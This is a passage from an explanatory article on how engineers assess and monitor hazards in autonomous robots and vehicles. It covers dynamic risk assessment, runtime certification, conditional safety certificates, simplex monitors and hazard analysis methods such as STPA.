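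They first left out the monster and the emerald, which gave a map of 23 situations. The shortest route took five moves but ran alongside the acid. For each move, the planner added one point plus the risk, in percent, of the situation the move led to. It then found the route with the lowest total using Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for networks. With a margin of two actions, the best route took nine moves and totaled 37 points, nine for the moves and about 28 for risk. The risk was about 8 percent near the start, where a ledge kept the agent close to the acid, and peaked at 11.1 percent one move before the exit. No route passed the acid with a greater margin.

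When they put the monster and the emerald back, the map grew to 816 situations joined by 1,662 actions. The agent now waited for the monster to reach the left corner before slipping past. Collecting the emerald with a margin of two took 42 moves, carried a risk of up to 37.5 percent and cost 111 points. Ertle's thesis gives the cost of leaving the emerald behind as 22, so the detour makes sense only if the emerald is worth at least 89 points. A robot with fixed barriers couldn't make that comparison, though somebody still has to set the emerald's value.

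The growth from 23 situations to 816 is a practical problem because a kitchen contains far more moving things than the example's single monster. Ertle suggests that robots may have to plan only a limited time ahead. That would make the calculation manageable, but the plan could then end before a bowl that takes ten minutes to melt has melted.

A deeper difficulty is that Ertle and colleagues assumed that all the underlying processes were free of faults and that the robot's representation of its relevant environment was complete. They acknowledged that these conditions were "not trivial", but their case for runtime assessment began with environments that engineers cannot fully describe, and the assessment works as intended only if the robot has a full description.

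The robot needs a complete description only of the kitchen in front of it, which is much less demanding than requiring a designer to describe every kitchen in advance. But getting all the "relevant" information can be difficult, because a robot could recognise every object in the room and still lack the attribute that matters, such as the bowl's material. Ertle and colleagues acknowledge that the robot cannot consider anything missing from its sensor data or other inputs.

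### Who writes the safety principles?

According to Ertle's thesis, engineers write most of the principles, and they do it before the robot goes into use. They begin with a hazard matrix, whose columns list the objects the robot may pick up and whose rows list the objects it may find around it. Every cell starts out marked "hazardous", and the engineers remove the mark only if they can find no dangerous interaction between the two objects. In Ertle's example, all nine graspable objects, including the fork and the spoon, stay marked as hazardous in combination with the kitchen stove.

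Starting with every cell marked is a good precaution, because a pair that the team forgets to discuss stays marked. But the matrix has no cell for an object that nobody has listed, or for a hazard that needs three objects. It also grows quickly. With 100 graspable objects and 300 others, it would have 30,000 cells, so Ertle recommends grouping objects into categories.

For each marked pair, the team multiplies a likelihood score by a consequence score. A salad bowl on a hot plate gets 8 × 100 = 800 for toxic vapour and 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 for a house fire. Anything above 1,000 is unacceptable and anything from 101 to 1,000 is undesirable, so both risks need a safety principle. The team then identifies why the pair is dangerous, in this case the bowl's material, and writes the principle about plastic instead of salad bowls.

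The principle also needs a formula for the risk. Ertle illustrates this with made-up estimates from five experts of how likely a fire is at various distances between plastic and a heat source. When the two touch, the estimates range from 5 to 15 percent and average 10. Ertle fits a curve to a cautious upper limit instead of the average. It starts at about 18 percent and reaches zero beyond 15 centimetres. He also prefers to treat every stove as hot, since a robot may misread the knobs, and he accepts the resulting false alarms to avoid missing hazards.

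Ertle applied the same caution to objects the robot can't identify. In one simulation, the recognition software is 90 percent confident that an object is a metal watering can, 7 percent that it is a plastic one and 2 percent that it is a petrol can. The remaining 1 percent covers anything else, and under a safety principle the robot treats unidentified objects as lethal. The robot can therefore respond to its own failure to recognise something, but not to a danger that nobody wrote down for a familiar object.

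So dynamic risk assessment still depends on hazard analysis. The robot can deal with any arrangement of the bowl and the stove, including ones engineers didn't foresee, but engineers still have to foresee that plastic and heat are a dangerous combination and give the robot the attributes it needs to detect it.

### Gun, coffee and cleaning solvent

Ertle also tested the method on a small wheeled robot. An overhead camera tracked the robot and a set of boxes. Each box had a printed pattern that the software used to identify what the box stood for, such as a person, a cooking plate or a power plug. The robot drove on a grid of 15 by 10 squares. It couldn't grip anything, so the experimenter placed objects on top of it. About once a second, a computer assessed the possible moves and made a new plan, weighing distance and risk against the benefit of reaching the goal. The plan could not include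 situations with a risk of 0.1 or more.

With nothing dangerous around, the robot drove straight to its goal, and when a person stood in the middle of the grid, it took a detour. When it carried a bowl of coffee, every route had too high a risk of scalding the person or spilling liquid on the power plug, so it stayed where it was. After the experimenter moved the objects, it found a way through. When the experimenter gave it a gun to carry, every square on the grid was too risky. The robot had no command for putting the gun down, so it retreated to the corner farthest from the person, which was the least risky action available. A simple rule against unsafe positions would not have distinguished between the corners, since all of them were unsafe.

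The robot kept cleaning solvent away from the hot cooking plate, as intended, but was free to carry it close past a person. The object list recorded the solvent as toxic, but none of the six safety principles covered toxic substances, so the label had no effect on the plan. Perfect recognition of the solvent and the person would not have changed what the robot did. Safety therefore requires a complete list of principles as well as a complete representation of the environment.

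### When the principles leave something out

Ertle writes that if two robots meet a new hazard and only one has a store of safety principles, nobody can guarantee that the one with the principles will behave more safely. It may even do worse, because built-in knowledge can cause an accident in a situation it doesn't fit. For example, a robot with a principle against leaving a bowl on the stove might put it on the stairs.

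Ertle and colleagues had suggested in 2010 that a robot could notice when it entered a new environment by measuring how familiar the place or task was, but they left this for later work. Such a measure would help in an unfamiliar building. In the solvent example, however, both objects were already in the robot's list, so an indicator that checked only for unfamiliar objects would not have given a warning.

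A direct test of the problem would remove a known hazard from the store and count how often the machine still avoided it. The arcade game couldn't be used for this test, because its one principle covered everything deadly in the game. The solvent run came close to such a test by accident. The thesis also includes a learning experiment with hazards the agent has no prior knowledge of.

That experiment uses reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from rewards and penalties. An agent had to get from a start square to a goal past the edge of a cliff. Each move lost the agent 1 point, and a fall lost it 500. For the first 500 attempts, the cliff was a single square. Ertle then lengthened it without warning for 1,500 attempts, and lengthened it again to 20 squares for the last 3,000, leaving one square as the only way round. The shortest safe route grew from 4 moves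 to 22 and then 42. In the last layout, an agent moving at random would reach the goal within 200 moves only about 7 times in a trillion attempts.

Ertle compared two standard learning algorithms, combined with several ways of deciding when to try something new. With well-chosen settings, most combinations soon found routes without falls after each change. With poor settings, some continued to fall because they kept experimenting at a steady rate, and one seemed to settle but began to unlearn the safe route after about 200 attempts. A method that needed no tuning learned more slowly, but its falls approached zero within 2,000 attempts, even on the longest cliff.

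These agents could recover from hazards that nobody had told them about, which the fixed safety principles could not do. But they had to fall off each new stretch of cliff to learn that it was there, so the results measure how quickly an agent stops having accidents. A household would not accept hundreds of fires while its robot learned to use a stove safely. Ertle calls this a "chicken-and-egg" dilemma and considers learning questionable from a safety point of view, although it may help with hazards that remain after the engineers have done their work.

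He discusses two less dangerous sources of new knowledge. Robots could report gaps to a central body, which would check the reports and send out corrected principles. One household's near miss might then protect the others, though the first household would already have faced the danger. The system could also derive a risk model from people's demonstrations of a task. Ertle tried this with ironing and with stacking objects safely, then re-examined one of the resulting models and used it in the dynamic risk assessment. A demonstration can pass on precautions that nobody thought to put in a matrix, such as where to rest a hot iron, but only if the demonstrator takes them.

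### Risk assessment on the road

The car industry had its own reason to be interested. Under its functional safety standard, ISO 26262, engineers carry out a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) during development. They consider what would happen if a part malfunctioned in different driving situations, and rate how severe the harm would be, how often the situation occurs and how well a driver could control it. These ratings determine an integrity level, which sets how rigorously they must develop the part. In a driverless car, there is no driver to control the situation, and the car's decisions can be dangerous even when nothing malfunctions.

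Several researchers therefore proposed that the vehicle do some of this assessment while it drives. *Run-Time Risk Mitigation in Automated Vehicles* (2017) models the possible causes of danger as processes with distinct phases, and combines them into a larger model with one "safest" state. The larger model has the same size problem as the arcade game, since ten causes with three phases each would give 59,049 combinations. In 2019, Weiss and Trapp used the name "dynamic safety management" for the wider idea of a system that manages its own safety in operation. At the 2021 DATE conference on electronic design, the organisers of one session asked whether it was reasonable for algorithms to determine integrity levels at runtime.

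In *Assuring safety of autonomous systems in dynamic environments*, Adler (2020), of the German research institute Fraunhofer IESE, names SINADRA, a method for situation-aware dynamic risk assessment, among the promising approaches. But Adler also says it is still unclear how to assure that an autonomous system will always understand its situation well enough to manage all the risks, which Ertle and colleagues had to assume in 2010. Chia (2025), in the University of Glasgow doctoral thesis *Real-time Recursive Risk Assessment For Autonomous Vehicles*, again starts from the complaint that HARA is static and its coverage is insufficient for vehicles in operation.

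Meanwhile, the purpose of having systems assess risk had partly changed. Ertle wanted robots to do it because their designers couldn't foresee every situation. According to Fraunhofer IESE, its LOPAAS project with the University of York and another Fraunhofer institute aims to let autonomous vehicles drive faster as well as more safely. If engineers fix a vehicle's behaviour in advance, they have to assume the worst case everywhere, and the vehicle may be too slow for anyone to want. A vehicle that can tell which streets are dangerous needs to slow down only on those.

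This is a sensible use of the method, but it makes omissions from the risk model more dangerous. Suppose a car would normally keep to 30 kilometres an hour in case a child runs out from between parked cars. Its risk model shows no parked cars or children, so the car is allowed to go at 50. At a deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, its braking distance grows from about 5 metres to about 14. If the model is right about the street, the passengers save time with little added risk. If something the model doesn't include comes into the road, the car may hit it where a slower car would have stopped in time.

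## From 2007: completing certification during operation

A machine that assesses risk as it moves still needs certification, or formal approval, before it goes into use. Certification usually relies on documents describing a finished product. From 2007, John Rushby, a computer scientist at the Californian research institute SRI International, argued that some of the checks required for certification should happen while the machine is running.

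### Approval of a finished system

In *Just-in-Time Certification* (2007), Rushby describes certification as a judgement based on claims about what will not go wrong, evidence such as test results, and an argument that connects them. Most standards specify only the evidence. DO-178B, then the main standard for aircraft software, specified which tests developers had to run and which documents they had to write, but left the claims and the argument largely implicit. This approach can work well for a product that closely resembles earlier ones, because long experience supports the prescribed methods.

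The approach also assumes that the system is fixed and that engineers can anticipate everything it will meet. Adaptive systems don't fit that assumption because they change their own behaviour in operation. One example is a flight controller that learns to fly an aircraft after damage changes its handling. Rushby points out in *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* that the requirements for such a controller are deliberately incomplete, so its developers have no clear way to comply with DO-178B.

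Ordinary software can raise a milder form of the problem. The configuration data for an airliner's shared computers can run to 50,000 lines, and a mistake there can disable many functions at once. Engineers can't test every configuration, but a program could check the one an aircraft is about to load. Rushby applied the same reasoning to machines in operation. A runtime check has to consider only the states a system can reach from its current state, while a designer has to anticipate every state it might ever reach. Rushby therefore thought runtime checks could be more credible than the design-time methods they came from.

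### What can wait and what cannot

Rushby wanted developers to write the safety case so that a computer could check parts of it. In *Runtime Certification* (2008), he proposed expressing the steps of the case as theorems, each stating that the design satisfies a claim if certain assumptions hold. The assumptions are then the things to monitor. For the casting robot, the claim might be that the arm stops before a worker can reach it, and the assumption might be that the brakes stop it within half a second. A program could time every stop and raise an alarm if one took longer.

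Only automated calculations can move to runtime in this way. A computer can check whether an assumption still holds, or whether one component is following the agreed rules for using another. People still have to decide which accidents to consider, how much risk to accept and whether the argument is convincing. Engineers must also analyse the models behind the runtime checks before the system is used, because a check against a wrong model is useless. Rushby says that runtime methods should not replace the usual work before deployment.

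Some assumptions are also impossible to monitor. In August 2005, a Boeing 777 near Perth, Australia, moved wildly because its autopilot was responding to essentially random data. The program that restarted the aircraft's motion-sensing unit assumed that at most one accelerometer was faulty, but two were. To monitor that assumption, the aircraft would have needed a reliable way of knowing which accelerometers had failed. As a partial remedy, Rushby suggests recording how software behaves during testing and raising an alarm when it behaves differently in use. Such an alarm may mean only that the testers missed a harmless case, so he thinks it may be best just to log it.

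The list of assumptions may be incomplete too. Rushby tried to build a complete list for a pair of identical controllers that shut down if their outputs disagree. An automated tool searched for any way a wrong output could get through, and he added an assumption each time it found one. After three assumptions, the tool proved that there were no more. One of the three was that two faulty controllers never produce the same wrong output. The list is complete relative to the model, like the eight combinations for the casting cell. The model contained no power supply, so the tool could not find that a bad voltage might upset both controllers in the same way. Rushby leaves that to a separate part of the safety case.

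### Certificates with conditions

Suppose a farmer couples one company's baler to another company's tractor, and the baler controls the tractor's speed and steering. Each company has shown its own machine is safe, but perhaps nobody has analysed the pair. With enough models of tractor and baler, there would be too many pairs to analyse them all.

Trapp and Schneider (2014), in *Safety Assurance of Open Adaptive Systems*, note that many safety standards prohibit systems from reconfiguring themselves in operation. They propose that machines instead exchange safety certificates when they connect. Schneider developed the method in a doctoral thesis, *Conditional safety certification for open adaptive systems* (2014), and named the certificates ConSerts, short for conditional safety certificates.

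A ConSert lists a machine's guarantees, which are safety properties it can offer to other machines. Each guarantee depends on demands, which are properties the machine needs from others, and on runtime evidence, such as a check that a sensor is healthy. Before the machine goes on sale, safety experts examine the whole certificate, including every variant. When machines connect, their computers only have to work out which conditions are true. They start with the machines that need nothing from the others and finish with the one responsible for the joint task. If several of that machine's guarantees hold, it uses the best one.

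### Two trucks and a failed sensor

*Engineering of Runtime Safety Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems with Digital Dependability Identities* (Reich, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) applies ConSerts to a platoon of two trucks. A person drives the leader, and a computer controls the follower's speed so it can stay close behind and save fuel. The follower needs to know the leader's speed, because if the leader is going more slowly than it reports, it can stop in a shorter distance than the follower expects.

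| Truck | Guarantee | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | Reported speed is at most 2 km/h too high | Wheel-speed sensors and engine-based speed estimate both healthy |
| Leader | Reported speed is at most 4 km/h too high | Engine-based speed estimate healthy |
| Follower | Safe platooning at a short distance | Leader's error at most 2 km/h, radio delay under 300 milliseconds, own speed measurement healthy |
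| Follower | Safe platooning at a longer distance | Leader's error at most 4 km/h, other conditions unchanged |

The safe distance comes from a published formula. Leaving out a term for any acceleration before the follower reacts, it is

d = v<sub>F</sub>t + v<sub>F</sub>²/(2b<sub>F</sub>) − v<sub>L</sub>²/(2b<sub>L</sub>)

where v<sub>F</sub> and v<sub>L</sub> are the speeds of follower and leader, b<sub>F</sub> and b<sub>L</sub> are their braking rates, and t is the follower's reaction time. Suppose both trucks report 80 km/h and brake at 6 metres per second squared, and the follower reacts in half a second. (These figures are illustrative.) With everything healthy, the follower must allow for a leader that is really doing 78 km/h, which gives a distance of 13.1 metres.

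Now the leader's wheel-speed sensors fail. Its 2 km/h guarantee lapses and only the 4 km/h one remains. The follower can no longer offer its best guarantee, so it falls back to the next one, assumes the leader may be doing only 76 km/h, and increases the gap to 15.1 metres. If the engine-based estimate fails as well, neither of the leader's guarantees holds and the platoon has to break up. Nobody needs to have analysed this pair of trucks with this fault, and the follower needs no information about what went wrong in the leader.

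The certificates help much less with a condition that nobody wrote into them. Reich and colleagues treat both braking rates as worst-case assumptions, which engineers must justify beforehand. Suppose the follower's brakes have overheated and can slow it at only 4 metres per second squared. The safe distance behind a leader with normal brakes is then about 34 metres, but neither certificate includes a condition on the brakes, so the follower would still accept 13 metres.

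The ConSerts in this example are part of a larger package called a digital dependability identity. During design, the package links each safety claim about a system or component to the argument, hazard analysis and test results that support it, so that engineers can trace what a change affects. The version on board the truck is much smaller and holds only what the truck needs to check conditions and respond to changes. The method therefore moves very little of the safety work to runtime. Reich and colleagues did the hazard analysis, fault trees and safety argument in the ordinary way, before either truck set off.

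### A simple controller in reserve

ConSerts help decide whether machines may work together. A different arrangement, called simplex, deals with a single component that engineers can't fully verify, such as a controller that has learned from examples. That component normally runs the machine. A monitor tracks how close the machine is to a limit, and a simpler, verified controller takes over if the machine gets too close. Rushby, in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, compares the limit to a guardrail. Seto and others proposed the term "simplex" in 1998 and Sha used it for aerospace in 2001, according to *ASTM F3269* by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues.

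The monitor must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the machine safe. A state is recoverable if the simple controller, starting from there, can keep the machine safe from then on, whatever happens within the limits the engineers have assumed. At each check, the monitor computes every state the machine could reach before the next check if the complex controller stayed in charge. The complex controller continues only if all of those states are recoverable. Otherwise, the simple controller takes over at once, while the machine is still in a recoverable state. A machine that starts in a recoverable state therefore always remains in one, provided the assumptions hold.

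Suppose a warehouse robot is moving at 2 metres per second towards a crate 1.2 metres away. Its brakes slow it at 2 metres per second squared, so it can stop in 1 metre and its state is recoverable. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the complex controller can accelerate by up to 1 metre per second squared. By the next check, the robot could be 0.995 metres from the crate and moving at 2.1 metres per second. At that speed it would need 1.10 metres to stop, so the simple controller must brake now.

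This calculation holds regardless of why the complex controller is driving at the crate, but only if the brakes perform as assumed. If the floor is wet and the brakes slow the robot at only 1.5 metres per second squared, the robot needs 1.33 metres to stop and hits the crate at about 0.6 metres per second, even though the monitor and both controllers have worked as designed.

The standards body ASTM turned this arrangement into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (ASTM, 2021) describes a safety monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions around a "complex function" that has not gone through the usual aviation checks. One worked example is an autopilot based on machine learning. Developers can update the complex function after certification with less repeated work, because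 the safety argument depends mainly on the parts around it. Those parts must meet the assurance level that the complex function would otherwise have needed.

Under the standard, as Nagarajan and colleagues explain, the developer sets out the conditions in which the complex function is meant to operate, such as a range of speeds. At every point in that range, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, the developer must supply it or forbid the aircraft to operate there. This rule is sensible, but it again requires an environment that can be defined. ASTM also states that the safe bounds and the thresholds for switching are "determined during design".

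### How well the monitors perform

A monitor can fail by missing a real problem or by raising a false alarm. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robot safety, defines the false-alarm rate as the share of successful runs that a monitor wrongly flags. It also lists alarm time as a metric, since a correct warning can come too late to be useful.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) tested a monitor, FAME, on failures of AI driving components that gave no error signal. FAME caught 29 of 31. It raised no false alarms in normal runs, from which the paper concludes with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at most 3.6 percent. That is a good test result, but a rate of 3.6 percent would be too high for everyday driving. If one run corresponded to one trip, a car making three trips a day could have a false alarm about every nine days, and some of those might involve braking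 hard on a clear road.

A false alarm can be more dangerous than the fault a monitor is meant to detect. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were recovering from a serious loss of control when their displays went blank. The display system had correctly measured a roll rate of more than 40 degrees per second, but treated it as implausible and reset itself. Rushby uses the case to argue that certifiers should be extremely concerned about whatever triggers a switch to another mode, even if they are relaxed about an adaptive controller meant only for an aircraft that would otherwise crash.

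Catching failures is useful only if the machine can then avoid them. *Dual Stress* (2026) reran 85 simulated collisions in which the monitor for a vehicle navigation system had given an alarm. Braking fully from the moment of the alarm prevented 82 of them. Because the test included only collisions with an alarm, it doesn't show how many the monitor would miss. The study also has not yet tested braking just as hard at moments without an alarm, so some of the benefit may come simply from braking.

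*RESCUE* (2026) studied four families of monitor on simulated robot arms and argues that a monitor should be judged together with the action it triggers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 tasks would fail, and a monitor catches 90 percent of failures with a 10 percent false-alarm rate. It raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If the only response is to stop and start again, the robot interrupts about two good runs for every bad one it catches. That may be worthwhile for a surgical robot but pointless for one that folds towels. All 262 failures in the experiments were tasks that ran out of time, so the results provide little evidence about injuries. The paper also warns that its false-alarm rates may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks, which is where an autonomous robot would most need the monitor.

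The properties a monitor checks can matter more than how well it checks them. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) simulated vehicles with faulty mission plans, some of which sent them into restricted zones without necessarily causing a collision. With no monitor, the rate of restricted-zone violations was 31 percent. A monitor that looked ahead, but only for dangers to the vehicle itself, detected none of the faults and left the rate unchanged. Another monitor had the right rules but applied them only to the vehicle's current state. It detected 41 percent of the faults, but mostly too late, and the violation rate fell only to 29 percent. The framework's own monitor, which predicts future states and checks them against the mission's limits, improved the success rate.

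### Limits on causes and limits on outcomes

All these methods can handle combinations of conditions that nobody considered together. The truck follows the right rule for a particular partner, fault and radio delay, and the warehouse robot brakes whatever mistake its complex controller has made. But, as with Ertle's safety principles, somebody had to write down the conditions and limits, so the methods still miss a hazard that depends on an unknown condition.

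A good reply to this objection is that a limit on an outcome can cover causes that nobody listed. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled fuel transfers between tanks, and the system put the apparently healthier one in charge. That computer produced the right commands but could not send them to the pumps. The computers indicated that they had not both failed, so the backup didn't start.

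Few analysts would have listed that sequence, and checking the computers against their detailed requirements would not have revealed it, because the requirements themselves were faulty. But Rushby notes that a monitor could have checked the fuel level in the tanks that feed the engines, and that the pumps ran at least once an hour. The second check needs a deadline because a monitor can detect that the pumps haven't run within an hour, but can't establish that they will never run. Neither check requires knowing how the computers might fail.

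A rule that a robot must keep half a metre from any object works the same way, whatever the object is. *Dual Stress* offers some evidence that such signals can also still work when the machine changes, because its alarm remained informative when the experimenters altered the simulated vehicle's tyre grip, weight and brakes. Engineers still need a list, but it is a list of harms, like the one Seward and colleagues proposed as a starting point in 1994.

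The reply works best when sensors can measure the approach of harm early and the machine has a safe response. An aircraft that must stay below a certain altitude meets both conditions fairly well. But "any object" covers only objects the sensors detect, and a robot may not detect a glass door. "Safety bags" are components that catch failures at runtime, whatever their cause. In principle, they would remove the need to analyse each adaptation, but in 2014 Trapp and Schneider judged their practical effectiveness still very limited.

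In a kitchen, it is harder to choose which outcome to limit. A distance limit can't protect the plastic bowl, because the robot has to put it down on something. A limit on the bowl's temperature would cover the stove, a hot oven door and a candle, though the robot would also need a safe way to pick up a softening bowl. Neither limit would stop the robot from pouring two cleaning products into the same bucket. It could do that while keeping its distance, using very little force and heating nothing, so chlorine gas might be the first measurable sign of danger.

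## From 2011: widening the search for hazards

Since runtime methods still depend on what somebody wrote down beforehand, other engineers tried to improve the search for hazards. They still analysed hazards at design time but changed what they listed. Some listed the things in the machine's surroundings, some the commands that pass between a controller and the machine, and some the kinds of harm that could result.

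### What a robot waiter wasn't sent to do

In 2011, researchers at Bristol Robotics Laboratory were helping to write ISO 13482, a safety standard for personal care robots, and wanted to add to its list of common hazards. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues, 2014) describes six sessions spent analysing a design for a robot waiter that would take an order, fetch the drink from a bar and deliver it. The team used SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for software, with guidewords such as "omission", "late" and "subtle". By applying these to the task of picking up a drink, they identified hazards such as the arm driving into the table and the grip being too weak to hold the cup.

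Those results were useful, but the team's discussion kept turning from the guidewords to the robot's surroundings. If the robot waiter crosses the floor too fast, it may knock over a chair or injure a child, and the team couldn't judge the severity without knowing which. The guidewords applied to the robot's internal functions, so they didn't help the team list what might be in its way. Dogramadzi and colleagues also worried that a tidy set of guidewords could mislead a manufacturer into thinking its assessment was complete.

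They responded by separating two kinds of task. Mission tasks are part of the robot's job, such as taking an order. Non-mission tasks are everything else it must do to keep working and avoid accidents, such as steering round a guide dog, a hole in the floor or a child who doesn't want a drink. The encounters that call for these tasks, known as non-mission interactions, are foreseeable but infrequent, and the team came to think that they might account for most of what the robot has to be able to do.

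The distinction also gives a more useful definition of autonomy than the one the 2010 argument relied on. An automatic machine performs only mission tasks, while people or barriers handle everything else. Driverless trains on a protected line are automatic in this sense, no matter how few staff they need. A robot waiter in a busy café is autonomous because it has to deal with the dog and the child itself.

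Earlier analysts had often considered only hazards related to a robot's mission. According to Dogramadzi and colleagues, the hazards published for a robotic walking aid that could cross a room by itself to reach a seated person included none from unrelated things in the room. Woodman, Winfield and colleagues (2012), in *Building Safer Robots*, also from Bristol, observed that methods for finding hardware and software hazards were well established, but that roboticists had paid little attention to hazards from the environment and the people in it. They added a checklist of such hazards to SHARD. A checklist is easy to use, but nobody can show that it covers every hazard.

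### Guidewords for the surroundings

The Bristol team wanted a list that didn't depend on remembering every object in the world. Their method, environmental survey hazard analysis, sorts the surroundings by general properties that a robot might perceive, such as shape and movement. The fullest trial was a 2012 master's project on a robot that guides elderly residents around a care home while they rest a hand on top of it. The examples below come from that project.

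| Group | Guidewords | Examples in the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental features | Areas, surfaces, terrain features, ambient conditions, other | Lifts, polished tiles, full-height mirrors, leaking gas |
| Obstacles and simple objects | Point, line, surface, volume | Lamps, doorsteps, spilt beads, wheelchairs |
| Agents, which move with a purpose | Automatic machines, autonomous robots, animals, people | Cleaning robots, guide dogs, children playing with the robot |

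For each item, the analyst records how the robot should interact with it, how the interaction could go wrong, what harm would follow and what could prevent it. The guide robot has wheels, so it should treat a staircase as a wall. If it doesn't detect the stairs, it may fall and hit the person it is guiding. The proposed precautions included a baby gate, a sensor pointing at the floor and a warning to users that the robot can't climb.

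Two groups had already tried the method at a workshop in September 2011. One group, which had four people and less than two hours, returned to the robot waiter and found hazards involving wet floors, broken glass and doorsteps. The other considered a rescue robot in a collapsed building. Its worksheet covered burning rooms and vertical drops, and its suggested remedies included hooks on the back of the robot.

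The trials also exposed difficulties. Participants needed help from the method's inventors, left one column of the worksheet unused, and in one session filled in the table so haphazardly that they could easily have skipped parts of it. In the rescue study, none of the researchers or supervisors knew enough about rescue work to be confident in the list. The care-home list came from brainstorming rather than a visit to a care home, and Dogramadzi and colleagues say this approach would not be good enough for a commercial product. Participants said the method made them consider issues they might otherwise have missed, but nobody measured how many hazards they still missed.

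Another weakness of the worksheet is that each row covers the robot and only one item. The care-home list includes cookers, under point obstacles, as a source of chemicals and odours. To identify the hazard in the bowl and stove example, the analyst would have to think of the plastic bowl unprompted while filling in the row for the cooker. Ertle's hazard matrix pairs the two objects, so an engineer could sensibly use the survey to find objects and the matrix to combine them.

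Dogramadzi and colleagues claim only that their method suits fairly simple robots with few tasks and predictable surroundings. As the tasks and places multiply, listing the interactions by hand takes too much work, and designers can no longer credibly claim to have found every foreseeable hazard. A more capable robot would have to recognise new features of its environment and work out how to stay safe around them. The team had set out to improve design-time analysis, but they reached much the same conclusion as Ertle and colleagues had in 2010.

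### Where a classification stops being complete

The Bristol team argued that its main categories were complete because everything is either background or an object, and every object has some shape. Seven years later, in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021) conceded that the guidewords had not been derived from first principles and had no rigorous proof of completeness.

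They wanted a proof partly for legal reasons. Under British safety law, as they explain it, a developer can defend itself by showing that a harm was not foreseeable, that further precautions were not reasonably practicable, or that the harm lay outside its responsibilities. The evidence has to be objective, so the developer can't just say that its analysts were careful. A classification that provably covers every category of thing would help, even if the analysts couldn't list every instance.

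Harper and Caleb-Solly therefore looked to ontology, the formal classification of what exists. Their framework has three layers. The most abstract contains categories such as objects and events, the next contains concepts for a whole field, such as road transport, and the last contains concepts for one application, such as driverless cars. They chose the existing Unified Foundational Ontology for the top layer, but found that its basic division between things that persist and things that happen was not logically complete, so they proposed two further categories.

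They expect to be able to complete the abstract layer, but think gaps will appear as soon as the categories have to describe a real field. An analyst can list every kind of road component, such as junctions, bends and straight sections, but these can be combined into an unlimited number of roads. The framework's advantage is that the analyst knows where the gap is. In a safety case, the team could state that it had considered every component but only certain combinations, and a reviewer could then ask about the rest.

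Ladkin had proposed a related approach, called ontological analysis, in 2005. It begins with a very simple description of the system and adds detail in small steps, with a mathematical proof that each version conforms to the one before. Ladkin's group had used this kind of refinement to check a mobile-phone protocol. Their first description was a queue, in which messages come out in the order they went in. Dirk Henkel wrote about a hundred pages of proofs connecting the queue to the full protocol. Anyone checking whether the requirements were right then had to examine only the queue.

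To apply this to safety, the analyst lists all the objects, properties and relations in a description. These form a small language, and the analyst uses HAZOP to look for every accident the language can express. Suppose the first description of a kitchen robot contains only objects, places and the relation "is on". The only accident it can express is that something is in the wrong place. If the next version adds materials and temperatures, the analyst can write "a plastic object is on a hot place" and must deal with it. The analyst still cannot describe two cleaning products mixed in a bucket until somebody adds liquids and the relation "is mixed with". HAZOP's guideword "as well as" then leads almost directly to the second liquid.

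This gives a precise meaning to completeness relative to a description. It also makes omissions easier to find, because a reviewer can check a short vocabulary more easily than hundreds of hazards. But the method doesn't supply words missing from the vocabulary. Ladkin admits that it helped that a queue describes reliable message transmission so well, and that other cases may be harder. There is no comparably simple description of what a robot should do in a kitchen.

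### Four steps round a water heater

Surveys and ontologies enlarge the description of the environment, whereas system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed, concentrates on control. Leveson holds that accidents come from inadequate control and not only from broken parts, so an analyst should look for commands that would be dangerous even if every component worked. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) sets out STPA's four steps and applies them to several systems, including a water heater. For a basic heater, before any adaptation, the analysis might go like this.

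1. Name the losses and hazards. The loss is that somebody gets scalded, and the hazard is water that is too hot.
2. Draw the control loop. A controller switches a heating element on and off, the element heats the water, and a thermometer sends the temperature back to the controller. The controller also holds a process model, which is its own picture of the state of the water and may be wrong.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. The analyst takes each command and considers what happens if the controller doesn't give it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early or too late, or keeps it up for too long or too short a time. Switching the heat off too late is unsafe, and so is switching it on when the water is already hot.
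4. Work out how each unsafe action could come about. The thermometer may have broken. It may also be working perfectly but sit beside the cold-water inlet, so that its reading stays low while the rest of the tank reaches a dangerous temperature.

A failure mode table would include a broken thermometer but could easily omit a badly placed one, because nothing has failed. STPA also makes the analyst consider what information the controller needs to give the right command. This is useful for autonomous machines, because many of their mistakes come from an incorrect model of their surroundings.

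### When the controller changes

Diemert and Weber wanted to use STPA for self-adaptive systems, such as the learning flight controller that Rushby discussed. Their water heater has a second control loop that adjusts how the first one responds, choosing from prepared settings according to conditions such as the flow of incoming water. The second loop monitors the heater, analyses the situation, plans a change and carries it out, using a shared store of knowledge. They call this loop the managing system and the heater the managed system.

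The managing system can be dangerous too. If its monitor is slow to record a change in the flow, the managing system may apply settings for conditions that no longer exist and let the water overheat. According to Diemert and Weber, most earlier methods for adaptive systems looked for hazards only in the managed system and assumed that the managing system worked correctly. For their heater's one hazard, they found eight unsafe control actions and 12 ways these could arise, and proposed 15 countermeasures.

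How much the analyst has to examine depends on the type of adaptation:

- Type 0 changes don't affect any safety function.
- Type I changes use only settings that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions.
- Type II settings are safe only in stated conditions, which the system must check first. The water heater belongs here.
- Type III covers systems whose options nobody has defined in advance, or whose options nobody can show to be safe until the system is running.

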